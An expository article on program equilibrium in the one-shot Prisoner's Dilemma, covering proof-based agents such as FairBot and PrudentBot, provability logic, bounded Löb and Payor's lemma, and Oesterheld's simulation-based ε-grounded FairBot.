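One can check these claims without searching for proofs. Statements built from □ and words like "and", "if" and "not" obey Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL, which logicians have studied since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. GL also has a simple interpretation, in which statements are true or false in a sequence of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. According to *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, on the online mathematics reference Arbital, "PA proves P" is true in a world if P is true in every lower world.

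World 0 has no lower worlds, so "PA proves P" is true there for every P, even 0 = 1. World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot rule out. PA+1 has an axiom that rules this out, so "PA+1 proves P" is true in a world if P is true in all the lower worlds except world 0.

In successively higher worlds, each program's move eventually stops changing, and the move it settles on is the one the program actually makes. If PA can prove that a program cooperates, then the program cooperates in every world.

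The table shows FairBot against PrudentBot.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | True | False | False |
| PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | True | True | True |
| PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot | True | True | True |
| **PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot** | True | True | True |
| **FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot** | True | True | True |

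In world 0, every provability claim is true, so FairBot cooperates with both DefectBot and PrudentBot, and both of PrudentBot's tests succeed. In world 1, FairBot defects against DefectBot because DefectBot did not cooperate in world 0. PrudentBot's first test succeeds because FairBot cooperated with it in world 0. Its second test excludes world 0, so it has nothing to check and also succeeds. In world 2, the second test covers world 1, where FairBot defects against DefectBot, as the test requires. All higher worlds repeat world 2, so FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other.

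If the second test used PA, world 0 would count, and FairBot cooperates with DefectBot there. The test would fail from world 1 on, so PrudentBot would defect from world 1 on and FairBot from world 2 on. Both players would get a payoff of 1.

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's move changes once.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | False | False | False |
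| PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | True | True | True |
| PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | True | True | False |
| **PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot** | True | True | False |
| **CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot** | True | True | True |

The second test succeeds in worlds 0 and 1 only because it has nothing to check there. In world 2 it checks world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails. It also fails in every higher world, so PrudentBot defects and gets 4.

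Working through the other matches in the same way gives these payoffs for the program named at the start of each row.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, so no program can get more than 3 against either. Two FairBots, two PrudentBots, or one of each therefore form a program equilibrium. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives FairBot paired with PrudentBot as an example of a strong equilibrium, since the two players also cannot both gain by switching together.

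PrudentBot defects against some programs with which it could safely cooperate. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. This variant is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. Against DefectBot, it cooperates in worlds 0 and 1 and defects only from world 2, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. As a result, PrudentBot and the variant defect against each other. PA+2 also excludes world 1, so a PrudentBot that used PA+2 for its second test would achieve mutual cooperation with the variant. Barasz and colleagues note that, in general, using a stronger system in the second test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it exploitable, because the first test alone prevents exploitation.

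### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a larger class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, after modal logic, the branch of logic that includes GL. A modal agent X decides its move by a fixed formula φ:

X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ).

Here p stands for "Z cooperates with X", and each q stands for "Z cooperates with Y", where Y is some simpler modal agent that X uses as a test case. PA must prove this equivalence for every opponent Z. Every p and q in the formula must appear inside a □, so X can respond only to what is provable about Z's moves.

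An agent that uses no test cases has rank 0. CooperateBot and DefectBot have rank 0, with formulas that are always true and always false, and so does FairBot, whose formula is □p. PrudentBot's formula is

□p and □(¬□⊥ → ¬q),

where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1 and q is "Z cooperates with DefectBot". The second half is the test in PA+1, since ¬□⊥ is the statement that PA is consistent. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it uses DefectBot, an agent of rank 0, as a test case. The requirement that test cases have lower rank prevents two agents from using each other as test cases in a circle.

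The first theorem is that any two modal agents have exactly one outcome against each other, and that a computer can find it. As in van der Hoek and colleagues' model, the outcome is a fixed point of the two players' rules, but here each □ depends only on lower worlds. World 0 determines the moves in world 1, these two worlds determine the moves in world 2, and so on, so the rules never allow two consistent answers or form a cycle that allows none.

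The moves must also eventually stop changing as the worlds go up. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains that "PA proves P" can change its value at most once, because once P is false in some world, the claim is false in every world above it. A modal agent's formula combines finitely many such claims, so its move can change only finitely often, whatever the opponent does. *A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding what GL proves is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast for every formula. It adds that the six authors' program was fast enough for the examples in their paper.

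The copier and the contrarian had no coherent outcome in van der Hoek and colleagues' model, but their modal versions do. The modal copier is FairBot, and the modal contrarian cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects. Both cooperate in world 0. In world 1 FairBot still cooperates and the contrarian defects, and from world 2 on both defect. The match therefore ends in mutual defection, even though a contrarian was meant to cooperate with a defector. The modal contrarian defects because FairBot's defection is true but not provable in PA.

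According to the second theorem, modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they are all robust to differences in how an opponent's code is written. If PA proves that two opponents make the same move against every possible program, a modal agent must treat them alike. CliqueBot treats an exact copy of itself and a reworded one differently, so it is not a modal agent.

The third theorem states that no agent of rank 0 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, which is why PrudentBot needs DefectBot as a test case. Suppose a rank-0 agent X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA likewise proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since a rank-0 agent considers only its opponent's move against it, X must treat FairBot and CooperateBot alike,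 and therefore cooperates with both.

### Why no modal agent is best

PrudentBot does better than FairBot in the payoff table, which raises the question of whether some modal agent is best. No program is best among unrestricted programs, because an opponent can recognize a program by its text and treat it differently. Modal agents cannot do this, but Barasz and colleagues found three other obstacles to a best modal agent.

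Opponents can reward strange behaviour. TrollBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot passes this test and gets a payoff of 3 against TrollBot, whereas FairBot and PrudentBot fail it and get 1. To win TrollBot's cooperation, an agent has to let DefectBot exploit it. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against at least one modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

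*Modal combat*, a reference page on LessWrong, claims that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, but this is wrong if "dominates" means doing at least as well against every opponent. A counterexample is an agent that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot and this agent cooperate with each other and get 3 each. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the agent defects against PrudentBot, which also defects, and they get 1 each.

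JustBot exposes a different weakness of modal agents. It contains a copy of FairBot's code and cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. The best reply is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which earns a payoff of 4. A program that recognises FairBot by its text can do this, but a modal agent cannot. FairBot and JustBot apply the same test to every opponent, so they behave identically, and the property that makes modal agents robust also forces them to make the same move against both.

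The last obstacle is that a modal agent can look only a limited distance ahead. For each number K there is an agent called WaitFairBot, which cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Since PA+K is in fact consistent, WaitFairBot resembles a FairBot with a stronger proof system, but weaker systems cannot prove that PA+K is consistent, so they cannot prove that WaitFairBot cooperates with anyone. On the chain of worlds, WaitFairBot defects in every world up to and including K. In a later world it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated in every world from K up to that one.

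Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They left out the proof because it was too long, but comparing the agents' moves world by world shows the idea. Up to world K, WaitFairBot makes the same moves as DefectBot. A modal agent's move in world K depends only on lower worlds, so it matches the agent's move against DefectBot. If K is large enough for the agent to have settled on defecting against DefectBot, it defects against WaitFairBot too, and WaitFairBot never cooperates. A version of FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) can cooperate with this WaitFairBot, but that version also fails to achieve mutual cooperation if WaitFairBot uses a larger K.

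These obstacles rule out the simplest standards of optimality, and Barasz and colleagues leave open whether some weaker one would work. Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, the limit on how far ahead an agent can look has more drastic effects. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* applies modal agents to the game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Every modal agent's move settles at some world, so an opponent that looks far enough ahead can choose the winning reply. For any finite collection of modal agents, one agent on the other side beats them all. So even if a player picks a modal agent at random, the opponent can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Since this holds for both players, the game has no Nash equilibrium when the players can submit only modal agents.

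## Does cooperation by proof survive a limit on the search?

No one could run a FairBot with an unlimited proof search. Oesterheld points out that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether PA proves it. A computer can check all possible proofs in order of length, but if none of them proves the statement, the search never ends. Against DefectBot, FairBot would therefore keep searching and never defect.

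FairBotₖ is a version that always gives an answer, because it stops at proofs of k characters:

```
if PA has a proof of at most k characters
that the opponent cooperates with this program:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

FairBotₖ is unexploitable for every k, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. But a small limit can make it defect against programs that cooperate. If k is 10, no useful proof fits, so it defects even against CooperateBot. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so a small limit makes it exploitable. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell note that a CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot. They expect a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, to be ample for a proof that DefectBot defects.

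Barasz and colleagues asserted that programs with limited searches could also cooperate, but this does not follow from Löb's theorem alone. Let C be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself". The theorem applies only if PA proves "if C has a proof, then C" for proofs of any length, but FairBotₖ's code guarantees this only for proofs of at most k characters.

### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

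Critch (2016) supplied the version for limited proofs that Slepnev's draft had left unproved, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. He called it the parametric bounded Löb's theorem. It covers a whole family of statements p[k], one for each number k, such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself". In the form that Critch, Dennis and Russell use, it is as follows:

Suppose PA proves that, for every k above some number k₁, if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. Then there is a number k₂ such that PA proves p[k] for every k above k₂.

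The theorem has conditions on the limit and on the proof system:

- The limit f(k) must be a computable, increasing function that grows faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits in k.
- The system must be able to write the number k in roughly as many characters as k has digits, and to introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof.
- Checking a proof must be cheap. For any proof of n characters, there must be another proof, of at most e·n characters, that the first one is valid. Here e is a constant that depends on the system.

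Critch's original theorem also allows systems in which checking costs more, as long as f(k) is large enough to cover the cost.

The proof follows that of Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. Take f(k) = k, the case FairBotₖ needs. For each k, let L[k] be the statement "if L[k] has a proof of at most √k characters, then p[k]".

1. Suppose L[k] has a proof of at most √k characters. Then there is a proof of at most e·√k characters that this proof is valid.
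2. Together, these two proofs yield a proof of p[k]. Its length is about (1 + e)·√k characters, plus a small amount for writing the digits of k.
3. When k is large, this total is less than k, because √k grows much more slowly than k. So p[k] has a proof of at most k characters and, by the assumption, p[k] is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish L[k] for all large k at once, in a single proof of fixed length. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits. For large enough k, the result fits within √k characters.
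5. L[k] is therefore true and has a proof of at most √k characters, so p[k] follows.

For example, suppose k is a trillion and e is 100. Then √k is a million, and the proof in step 2 takes about 101 million characters, far below the limit of a trillion. The argument works at this k if the proof in step 4 fits into a million characters.

These steps do not trace the program's search. A proof that wrote out a search through all strings of up to k characters would far exceed the k-character limit.

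### What the theorem gives FairBot, and at what cost

FairBotₖ is written to cooperate with a copy of itself if there is a proof of at most k characters that it will. This is the theorem's assumption with f(k) = k, so FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy whenever k is large enough.

Critch also proved that two FairBots with different code and different limits cooperate if both limits exceed some common threshold, so the players do not have to agree on a limit beforehand. Each program's search limit includes an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code, since a proof about a long program may need to be longer. The opponent need not be a FairBot, as long as PA can prove that it cooperates whenever a sufficiently short proof shows that the other player cooperates with it. As with unlimited searches, two FairBots whose limits exceed the threshold form a program equilibrium.

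Critch, Dennis and Russell extended the result to programs that make random choices. Their probabilistic FairBot cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When the search limit k is large, two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these lower bounds are 0.8 and 0.81.

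None of this makes the running time practical. The sample code in the same paper tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 100 printable characters, there are 100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters, so even a proof that short would take too long to find.

Critch, Dennis and Russell reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. This is a fair reply for opponents of a familiar design, but it requires some of the advance planning that made CliqueBot impractical, and the three researchers acknowledge a trade-off between speed and flexibility. Reordering the search also doesn't speed up a match against DefectBot. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so the simple version of the program must try every string up to the limit before it defects.

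Software for writing and checking proofs, such as HOL and Coq, searches far more efficiently than this. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjecture that two FairBots built with such tools could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem.

### CIMCIC

FairBotₖ has to prove outright that its opponent cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell also introduced a program that can make do with less, CIMCIC, whose name stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

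```
if PA has a proof of at most k characters that
"if this program cooperates, the opponent cooperates":
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

CIMCIC is unexploitable. It cooperates only if it has proved that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, its opponent does too.

Van der Hoek and colleagues had considered the same condition without requiring a proof, and found no coherent outcome against DefectBot. Requiring a proof removes the contradiction. If CIMCIC could prove "if I cooperate, DefectBot cooperates", it would cooperate and make the statement false, so it finds no such proof and defects. The statement is then true because its first half is false, but CIMCIC cannot prove it within its limit.

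Cooperation between exact copies is easier to prove for CIMCIC than for FairBot. When CIMCIC plays a copy of itself, both halves of the "if" statement it has to prove are the same sentence, "CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC". Any statement of the form "if X, then X" has a very short proof, so the copies don't need Löb's theorem to cooperate.

Critch, Dennis and Russell nevertheless derive the result from the bounded theorem, and their argument also works when the programs differ. Suppose there is a proof of at most k/2 characters that both players cooperate. A few more lines turn it into a proof that if one cooperates, so does the other. For large k, this longer proof fits within k characters, so both players cooperate. The theorem, with f(k) = k/2, then shows that they cooperate even without the supposition. Critch, Dennis and Russell prove in the same way that CIMCIC and FairBotₖ cooperate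 with each other.

DIMCID, the mirror image of CIMCIC, defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Two DIMCIDs defect against each other, as two CUPODs do.

### Failed searches and PrudentBot

The bounded theorem helps when both programs' searches succeed, but matches in which one search fails are harder to settle. With unlimited searches, FairBot exploits CUPOD because PA can never prove that a statement has no proof. But PA can prove that a statement has no proof of at most k characters, by checking every string up to that length. A proof by this method is much longer than k characters, but a shorter one might exist, so the argument for unlimited searches no longer applies. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjecture that FairBotₖ still defects while CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. They also left open what CIMCIC does against CUPOD and what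 FairBotₖ does against DIMCID.

Barasz and colleagues' method of working through numbered worlds doesn't show how long proofs must be, because it treats all proofs alike, whatever their length. Critch, Dennis and Russell therefore ask for a version of provability logic that records how long each proof must be. The program that computes the outcomes of matches between modal agents could then also report the search limits the agents need.

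Another of their open problems is whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. They thought existing methods might be enough to build one, and a simple construction seems to work for exact copies. It limits each of PrudentBot's two searches to proofs of at most k characters. To cooperate with its copy, PrudentBot must prove in PA+1 that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy does defect, because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 can prove this for every k at once from its axiom that PA is consistent. Applying that general proof to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, so the result fits within the limit when k is large. The other search, for a proof that the copy cooperates, then works as it does for FairBotₖ, and the bounded theorem gives mutual cooperation. PrudentBot would still defect against CooperateBot, because PA+1 cannot prove that CooperateBot defects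 against DefectBot.

This sketch does not cover PrudentBots with different limits or different code. Oesterheld also cautions that which proofs a program searches matters more for PrudentBot than for FairBot.

### Payor's lemma

Critch, Dennis and Russell were not entirely happy with the proof of Löb's theorem, because the statement L has no obvious connection to what the players are doing. In 2023 Critch published an alternative that does without L, based on a lemma by James Payor. The post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, applies it to groups of any size. Payor's lemma is as follows:

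If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, interprets □x → x as the claim that the group is trustworthy: if it can verify that it will cooperate, it will. The lemma then concerns a group that cooperates whenever it can verify that it is trustworthy. The proof is short:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true, because an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is.
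2. So if x is provable, □x → x is provable too.
3. By the assumption, if □x → x is provable, then x. Combined with step 2, this gives □x → x.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of □x → x, so PA proves that □x → x is provable.
5. By the assumption again, x.

Löb's proof has to construct L and needs PA to prove the general rule "if a statement is provable, then it is provable that it is provable". Payor's proof needs neither, because the programs' rule already contains the self-reference that L supplies, and step 4 relies only on the simpler fact that once PA has proved a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic in Payor's proof, compared with about 18 in a proof that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

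In Critch's application, each player cooperates if it can prove the statement "if every player can prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". The players may use different extensions of PA. Together, their rules satisfy the assumption of the lemma, so they all cooperate.

Critch's rule improves the proof of cooperation more than it changes the players' behaviour. Demski (2025) notes in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that when □ means provability, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x by Löb's theorem. A player who follows Critch's rule in PA therefore acts just like one who searches directly for a proof that everyone cooperates.

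Payor's lemma has no established version yet for proofs of limited length. The constructions in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) all use proofs of any length, and Payor names a limit on length as the next step. A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* conjectured a version that distinguishes short, medium and long proofs, but had not worked out the lengths.

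Another commenter noticed that a player would also cooperate if it could prove that *no* proof of cooperation exists, since an "if" statement with a false first half is true. This is harmless when proofs can be any length, because PA can never prove that no such proof exists. But suppose the inner □ covers only short proofs, while the player may search for much longer ones. Against DefectBot, the player could then check every short string, prove that none is a proof of mutual cooperation, and cooperate for that reason. A bounded version would have to set the two limits to prevent this.

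*Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (Demski, 2023) replaces "x is provable" with "x has a probability above c", where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Löb's theorem fails under this change because its proof combines uncertain beliefs. If "a implies b" and a each have a probability above 0.9, b is only sure to have a probability above 0.8, so its probability can fall below the threshold. Payor's proof avoids this problem because step 2 passes only from x to □x → x, which follows from x and is therefore at least as probable.

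Demski warned that this was not a final result, because he had not shown that his assumptions about probability are consistent once statements can refer to their own probabilities. Kumar (2023) argues in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that these assumptions hold in a logic that Christiano and others developed for such statements. But no computer can calculate the probabilities in that logic, and Kumar later called the post's framing "somewhat confused". In 2025 Demski still did not know how to turn the probabilistic lemma into a general procedure for making decisions.

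## How can programs cooperate by running each other?

If two programs each run the other and copy its move, neither finishes, because every copy waits for an answer from the next. Oesterheld gets around this in *Robust program equilibrium* by letting the program occasionally cooperate without looking at its opponent. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has one setting, a small probability ε (epsilon) that its author chooses:

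```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program on this program's code
    and make the same move
```

The simulation-based approach needs no axioms or proof search. The online post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* implements it in five lines of Python.

### How a match ends

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.01. Player 1's program might run as follows:

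1. Player 1's program draws a random number. The draw misses the 1% that triggers cooperation, so the program runs player 2's program.
2. The simulated copy of player 2's program makes its own draw, also misses, and runs player 1's program.
3. This inner copy of player 1's program hits the 1% and cooperates without running anything.
4. The simulated copy of player 2's program makes the same move, so it cooperates.
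5. Player 1's program copies that move and cooperates.

A chain of simulations can end only when some copy hits the 1% chance of cooperating immediately. Every other copy passes that move back unchanged, so the real move is cooperation however long the chain is. Player 2's program runs a separate chain with its own random numbers, so the two chains usually differ in length, but both end in cooperation.

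A chain goes on forever only if every draw misses. The chance that a chain reaches at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, about 37% of chains reach 100 simulations, and about one in 23,000 reaches 1,000. The chance approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1, even though an endless series of misses is conceivable.

The small chance of cooperating also selects mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which van der Hoek and colleagues' model could not do for two copiers. Let x and y be the probabilities that two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate with each other. Each cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the other, so

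x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x.

If ε were 0, these equations would reduce to x = y, which allows mutual cooperation, mutual defection and everything in between. For any positive ε, the only solution is x = y = 1. A positive ε therefore ensures mutual cooperation, as Löb's theorem does for proof-based FairBots.

The same method gives an answer for the copier and the contrarian, which had no coherent outcome in that model. If an ε-grounded FairBot plays a program that runs its opponent and makes the opposite move, the second equation becomes y = 1 − x, and the solution is x = 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.01, FairBot cooperates 50.25% of the time and the contrarian 49.75%.

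### Why defecting doesn't pay

An opponent that always defects gets 4 when FairBot cooperates outright. The rest of the time FairBot runs the opponent, sees it defect and defects too, which leaves the opponent with 1. On average the opponent gets

4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

With ε = 0.01, a program that always defects averages 1.03, when it could get 3 by cooperating. Always defecting brings no gain as long as ε is at most 2/3.

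An opponent might instead defect only some of the time, say with probability q. Each player's choice adds a fixed amount to the payoffs whatever the other does, so the effects of this are easy to add up. The opponent gains q from its own defections. FairBot copies it and so defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and each of those defections costs the opponent 3. The opponent's average payoff is

3 + q − 3(1 − ε)q = 3 − (2 − 3ε)q.

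If ε is below 2/3, this is highest when q is 0, so the best reply is to always cooperate. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. The players don't have to use the same ε. According to Oesterheld's later note on compatibility, the condition is that both values are at most 2/3 and at least one is above 0.

The argument depends on the opponent defecting with the same probability in the simulation and in the real game. It does, because it receives the same input both times, FairBot's code, and can't tell which run is real. It therefore can't do better by cooperating when FairBot is testing it and defecting when the move counts. It may draw different random numbers in the two runs, but they come from the same distribution, so its probability of defecting doesn't change.

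An opponent doesn't gain by stalling either. The ε-grounded FairBot has no time limit, so a slow opponent only makes the match longer. If the opponent never returns an answer and the rules count this as defection, it gets 1 + 3ε, like any other defector.

FairBot looks only at what its opponent does, so rewording the opponent's code makes no difference. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give as a main advantage of simulation-based programs that they treat two opponents alike if the opponents act alike.

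However, the ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, unlike proof-based FairBot. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and gets 0 when it does, so its average payoff is 1 − ε instead of 1.

An author can avoid even this loss by setting ε to 0, as long as the other author picks a positive value. With ε at 0, the program is the plain copier that failed against itself, but it halts and cooperates against an ε-grounded FairBot because the other program's random draws end the chain of simulations. Each author would therefore slightly prefer the other to supply the randomness, but if both set ε to 0, the programs run forever.

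### What a small ε costs

A smaller ε makes the program safer but slower. Let N be the average number of nested simulations when two copies with the same ε meet. With probability 1 − ε the program runs one simulation, and the simulated program then needs N more on average. So N = (1 − ε)(1 + N), which gives

N = (1 − ε)/ε.

The table compares several values of ε.

| ε | Average number of simulations against a copy | DefectBot's average payoff against FairBot | FairBot's average payoff against DefectBot |
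|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1.003 | 0.999 |

If only one of the two programs has a positive ε, the chain can end only at every other step, so it is about twice as long. A program with ε = 0.01 that meets a plain copier runs 198 simulations on average.

In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, calls this wasteful. Two proof-based FairBots need only the time it takes to find one proof, while two ε-grounded FairBots keep simulating each other, which takes longer when ε is smaller and yields no new information. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests handing both programs to a compiler, software that analyses code before running it and looks for shortcuts. A compiler that recognised two ε-grounded FairBots could draw the length of the chain at random, with the right odds, instead of running every simulation. It could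 even skip the draw and output cooperation at once, because the innermost simulation always cooperates and every program above it copies that result.

Filan replies that such a compiler is in effect checking for some kinds of proof. That is true, but the compiler needs only a few shortcuts, whereas proof-based FairBot searches through proofs in general. The shortcut also depends on recognising the opponent's code, as CliqueBot does, but failing to recognise an ε-grounded FairBot matters much less, because the programs then run the full chain and still cooperate.

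The wasted computation hardly matters in a game as small as the Prisoner's Dilemma, since an ordinary computer can run 99 nested copies of a five-line program in a fraction of a second. It would matter more if the programs did a lot of other computing each time they ran.

### Should the program exploit CooperateBot?

The ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, as proof-based FairBot does. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this, but in the AXRP interview Oesterheld is less sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a flaw. He sees no reason to cooperate with an inanimate object that happens always to cooperate, but somebody who knows the theory and submits CooperateBot may have a reason for doing so.

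He describes a scheme in which the players, rather than the programs, make the random choice. It uses a list of programs:

- Level 0 is CooperateBot.
- Level 1 runs the opponent against level 0 and copies its move.
- Level 2 runs the opponent against level 1 and copies its move, and so on.

The player picks a level at random and submits the program at that level. An opponent that reads CooperateBot's code may be facing the real CooperateBot or may be inside a test that level 1 is running.

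Suppose the player chooses level n with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, with ε = 0.01. The chance of level 0 is 1% and the chance of level 1 is 0.99%. An opponent that defects only against CooperateBot gains 1 if the player submitted level 0. If the player submitted level 1, that program detects the defection and defects, so the opponent loses 3. On average the opponent gains 0.01 from the first case and loses 0.0297 from the second. More generally, defecting against any one level gains 1 at that level and loses 3 at the next, which is 1 − ε times as likely. Defecting therefore brings no net gain on average if ε is at most 2/3, the same limit as for the ε-grounded FairBot.

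This justifies cooperating with CooperateBot only if someone might be testing how the program treats it. Filan worries that a program that reasoned this way about everything it met would have to consider what a water bottle might have done if physics were different. Oesterheld accepts that a program that exploited CooperateBot and still cooperated robustly with its own copies would be desirable, but thinks it would be difficult to build using simulation.

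### Earlier versions

Before Oesterheld described the ε-grounded FairBot, Jessica Taylor proposed essentially the same program, called NicerBot, in a comment on an online post by Stuart Armstrong. NicerBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise uses a reflective oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. Oesterheld mentions her comment in a footnote and also credits a private conversation with Abram Demski. A version that an ordinary computer can run appears to be even older. A commenter posted it in a 2013 LessWrong thread about a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs.

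A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above or below a threshold, even if that program also consults the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when the probability equals the threshold.

With such an oracle, NicerBot doesn't need a chain of simulations. The equations for x and y above still apply, so two NicerBots are certain to cooperate. Filan remarks in the interview that plain copying could also work with a reflective oracle, depending on the oracle. Without ε, any shared probability of cooperation, including zero, satisfies the equations, so different oracles may give different probabilities.

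What Oesterheld's paper added was a general method for constructing such programs, with proofs, based on a comparison with repeated games.

### A repeated game inside a single move

Tit for tat is the best-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. According to *direct reciprocity*, an online introduction to the subject, it won a tournament with 62 entries, many of them designed to counter it.

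The ε-grounded FairBot plays tit for tat through nested simulations. The innermost simulation is the first round, where a program cooperates without having seen a move. Each step outwards is another round, in which a program copies the move it has just seen. The last round produces the real move. Each program stops simulating with probability ε, so the number of rounds is random and averages 1/ε.

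The payoffs match as well. An ordinary repeated game that ends after each round with probability 0.01 lasts 100 rounds on average. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 103, or 1.03 per round. DefectBot also gets 1.03 on average against an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01. Only the final round counts in the program game, but any round may be the final one, so the final round's average payoff is the same as a typical round's.

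The limit of 2/3 also has a counterpart in the repeated game. Defecting once against tit for tat gains 1 in that round and loses 3 in the next, if there is one. Defecting therefore doesn't increase the expected payoff if the game continues after each round with probability at least 1/3, meaning that it ends with probability at most 2/3.

The random ending is essential to cooperation. If the number of rounds were fixed and known, players would defect in the last round because nobody could punish them afterwards. Defecting in the second-to-last round would then carry no further penalty, and the same reasoning would apply back to the first round. Inside the simulations, no round is known to be the last, so this reasoning can't begin.

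### Turning other strategies into programs

The same construction works for any strategy that consists of a first move and a rule for replying to the opponent's last move. Oesterheld calls the resulting program an ε-grounded π-bot, where π (pi) stands for the strategy:

```
with probability ε:
    make the strategy's first move
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program on this program's code
    and make the strategy's reply to that move
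```

In *direct reciprocity*, these strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma are called reactive, and each is described by two probabilities, that of cooperating after the opponent has cooperated and that of cooperating after it has defected. The table lists four reactive strategies and the program each one becomes.

| Strategy | First move | Chance of cooperating after cooperation | Chance of cooperating after defection | As a program |
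|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 | Acts like CooperateBot |
| Always defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | Acts like DefectBot |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | ε-grounded FairBot |
| Generous tit for tat | Cooperate | 1 | Small | A more forgiving FairBot |

Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies they are based on and elicit the same responses from opponents. For instance, if cooperation is the best reply to a strategy in the repeated game, it should also be the best reply to the corresponding program in the program game.

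One inherited property is exploitability, which he measures by how much more the opponent gets than the player. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat gets 4 less in the first round and the same amount in every later round. If the game ends after each round with probability ε, the gap averages 4ε per round. In the program game, DefectBot gets 1 + 3ε and the ε-grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε, so the gap is also 4ε.

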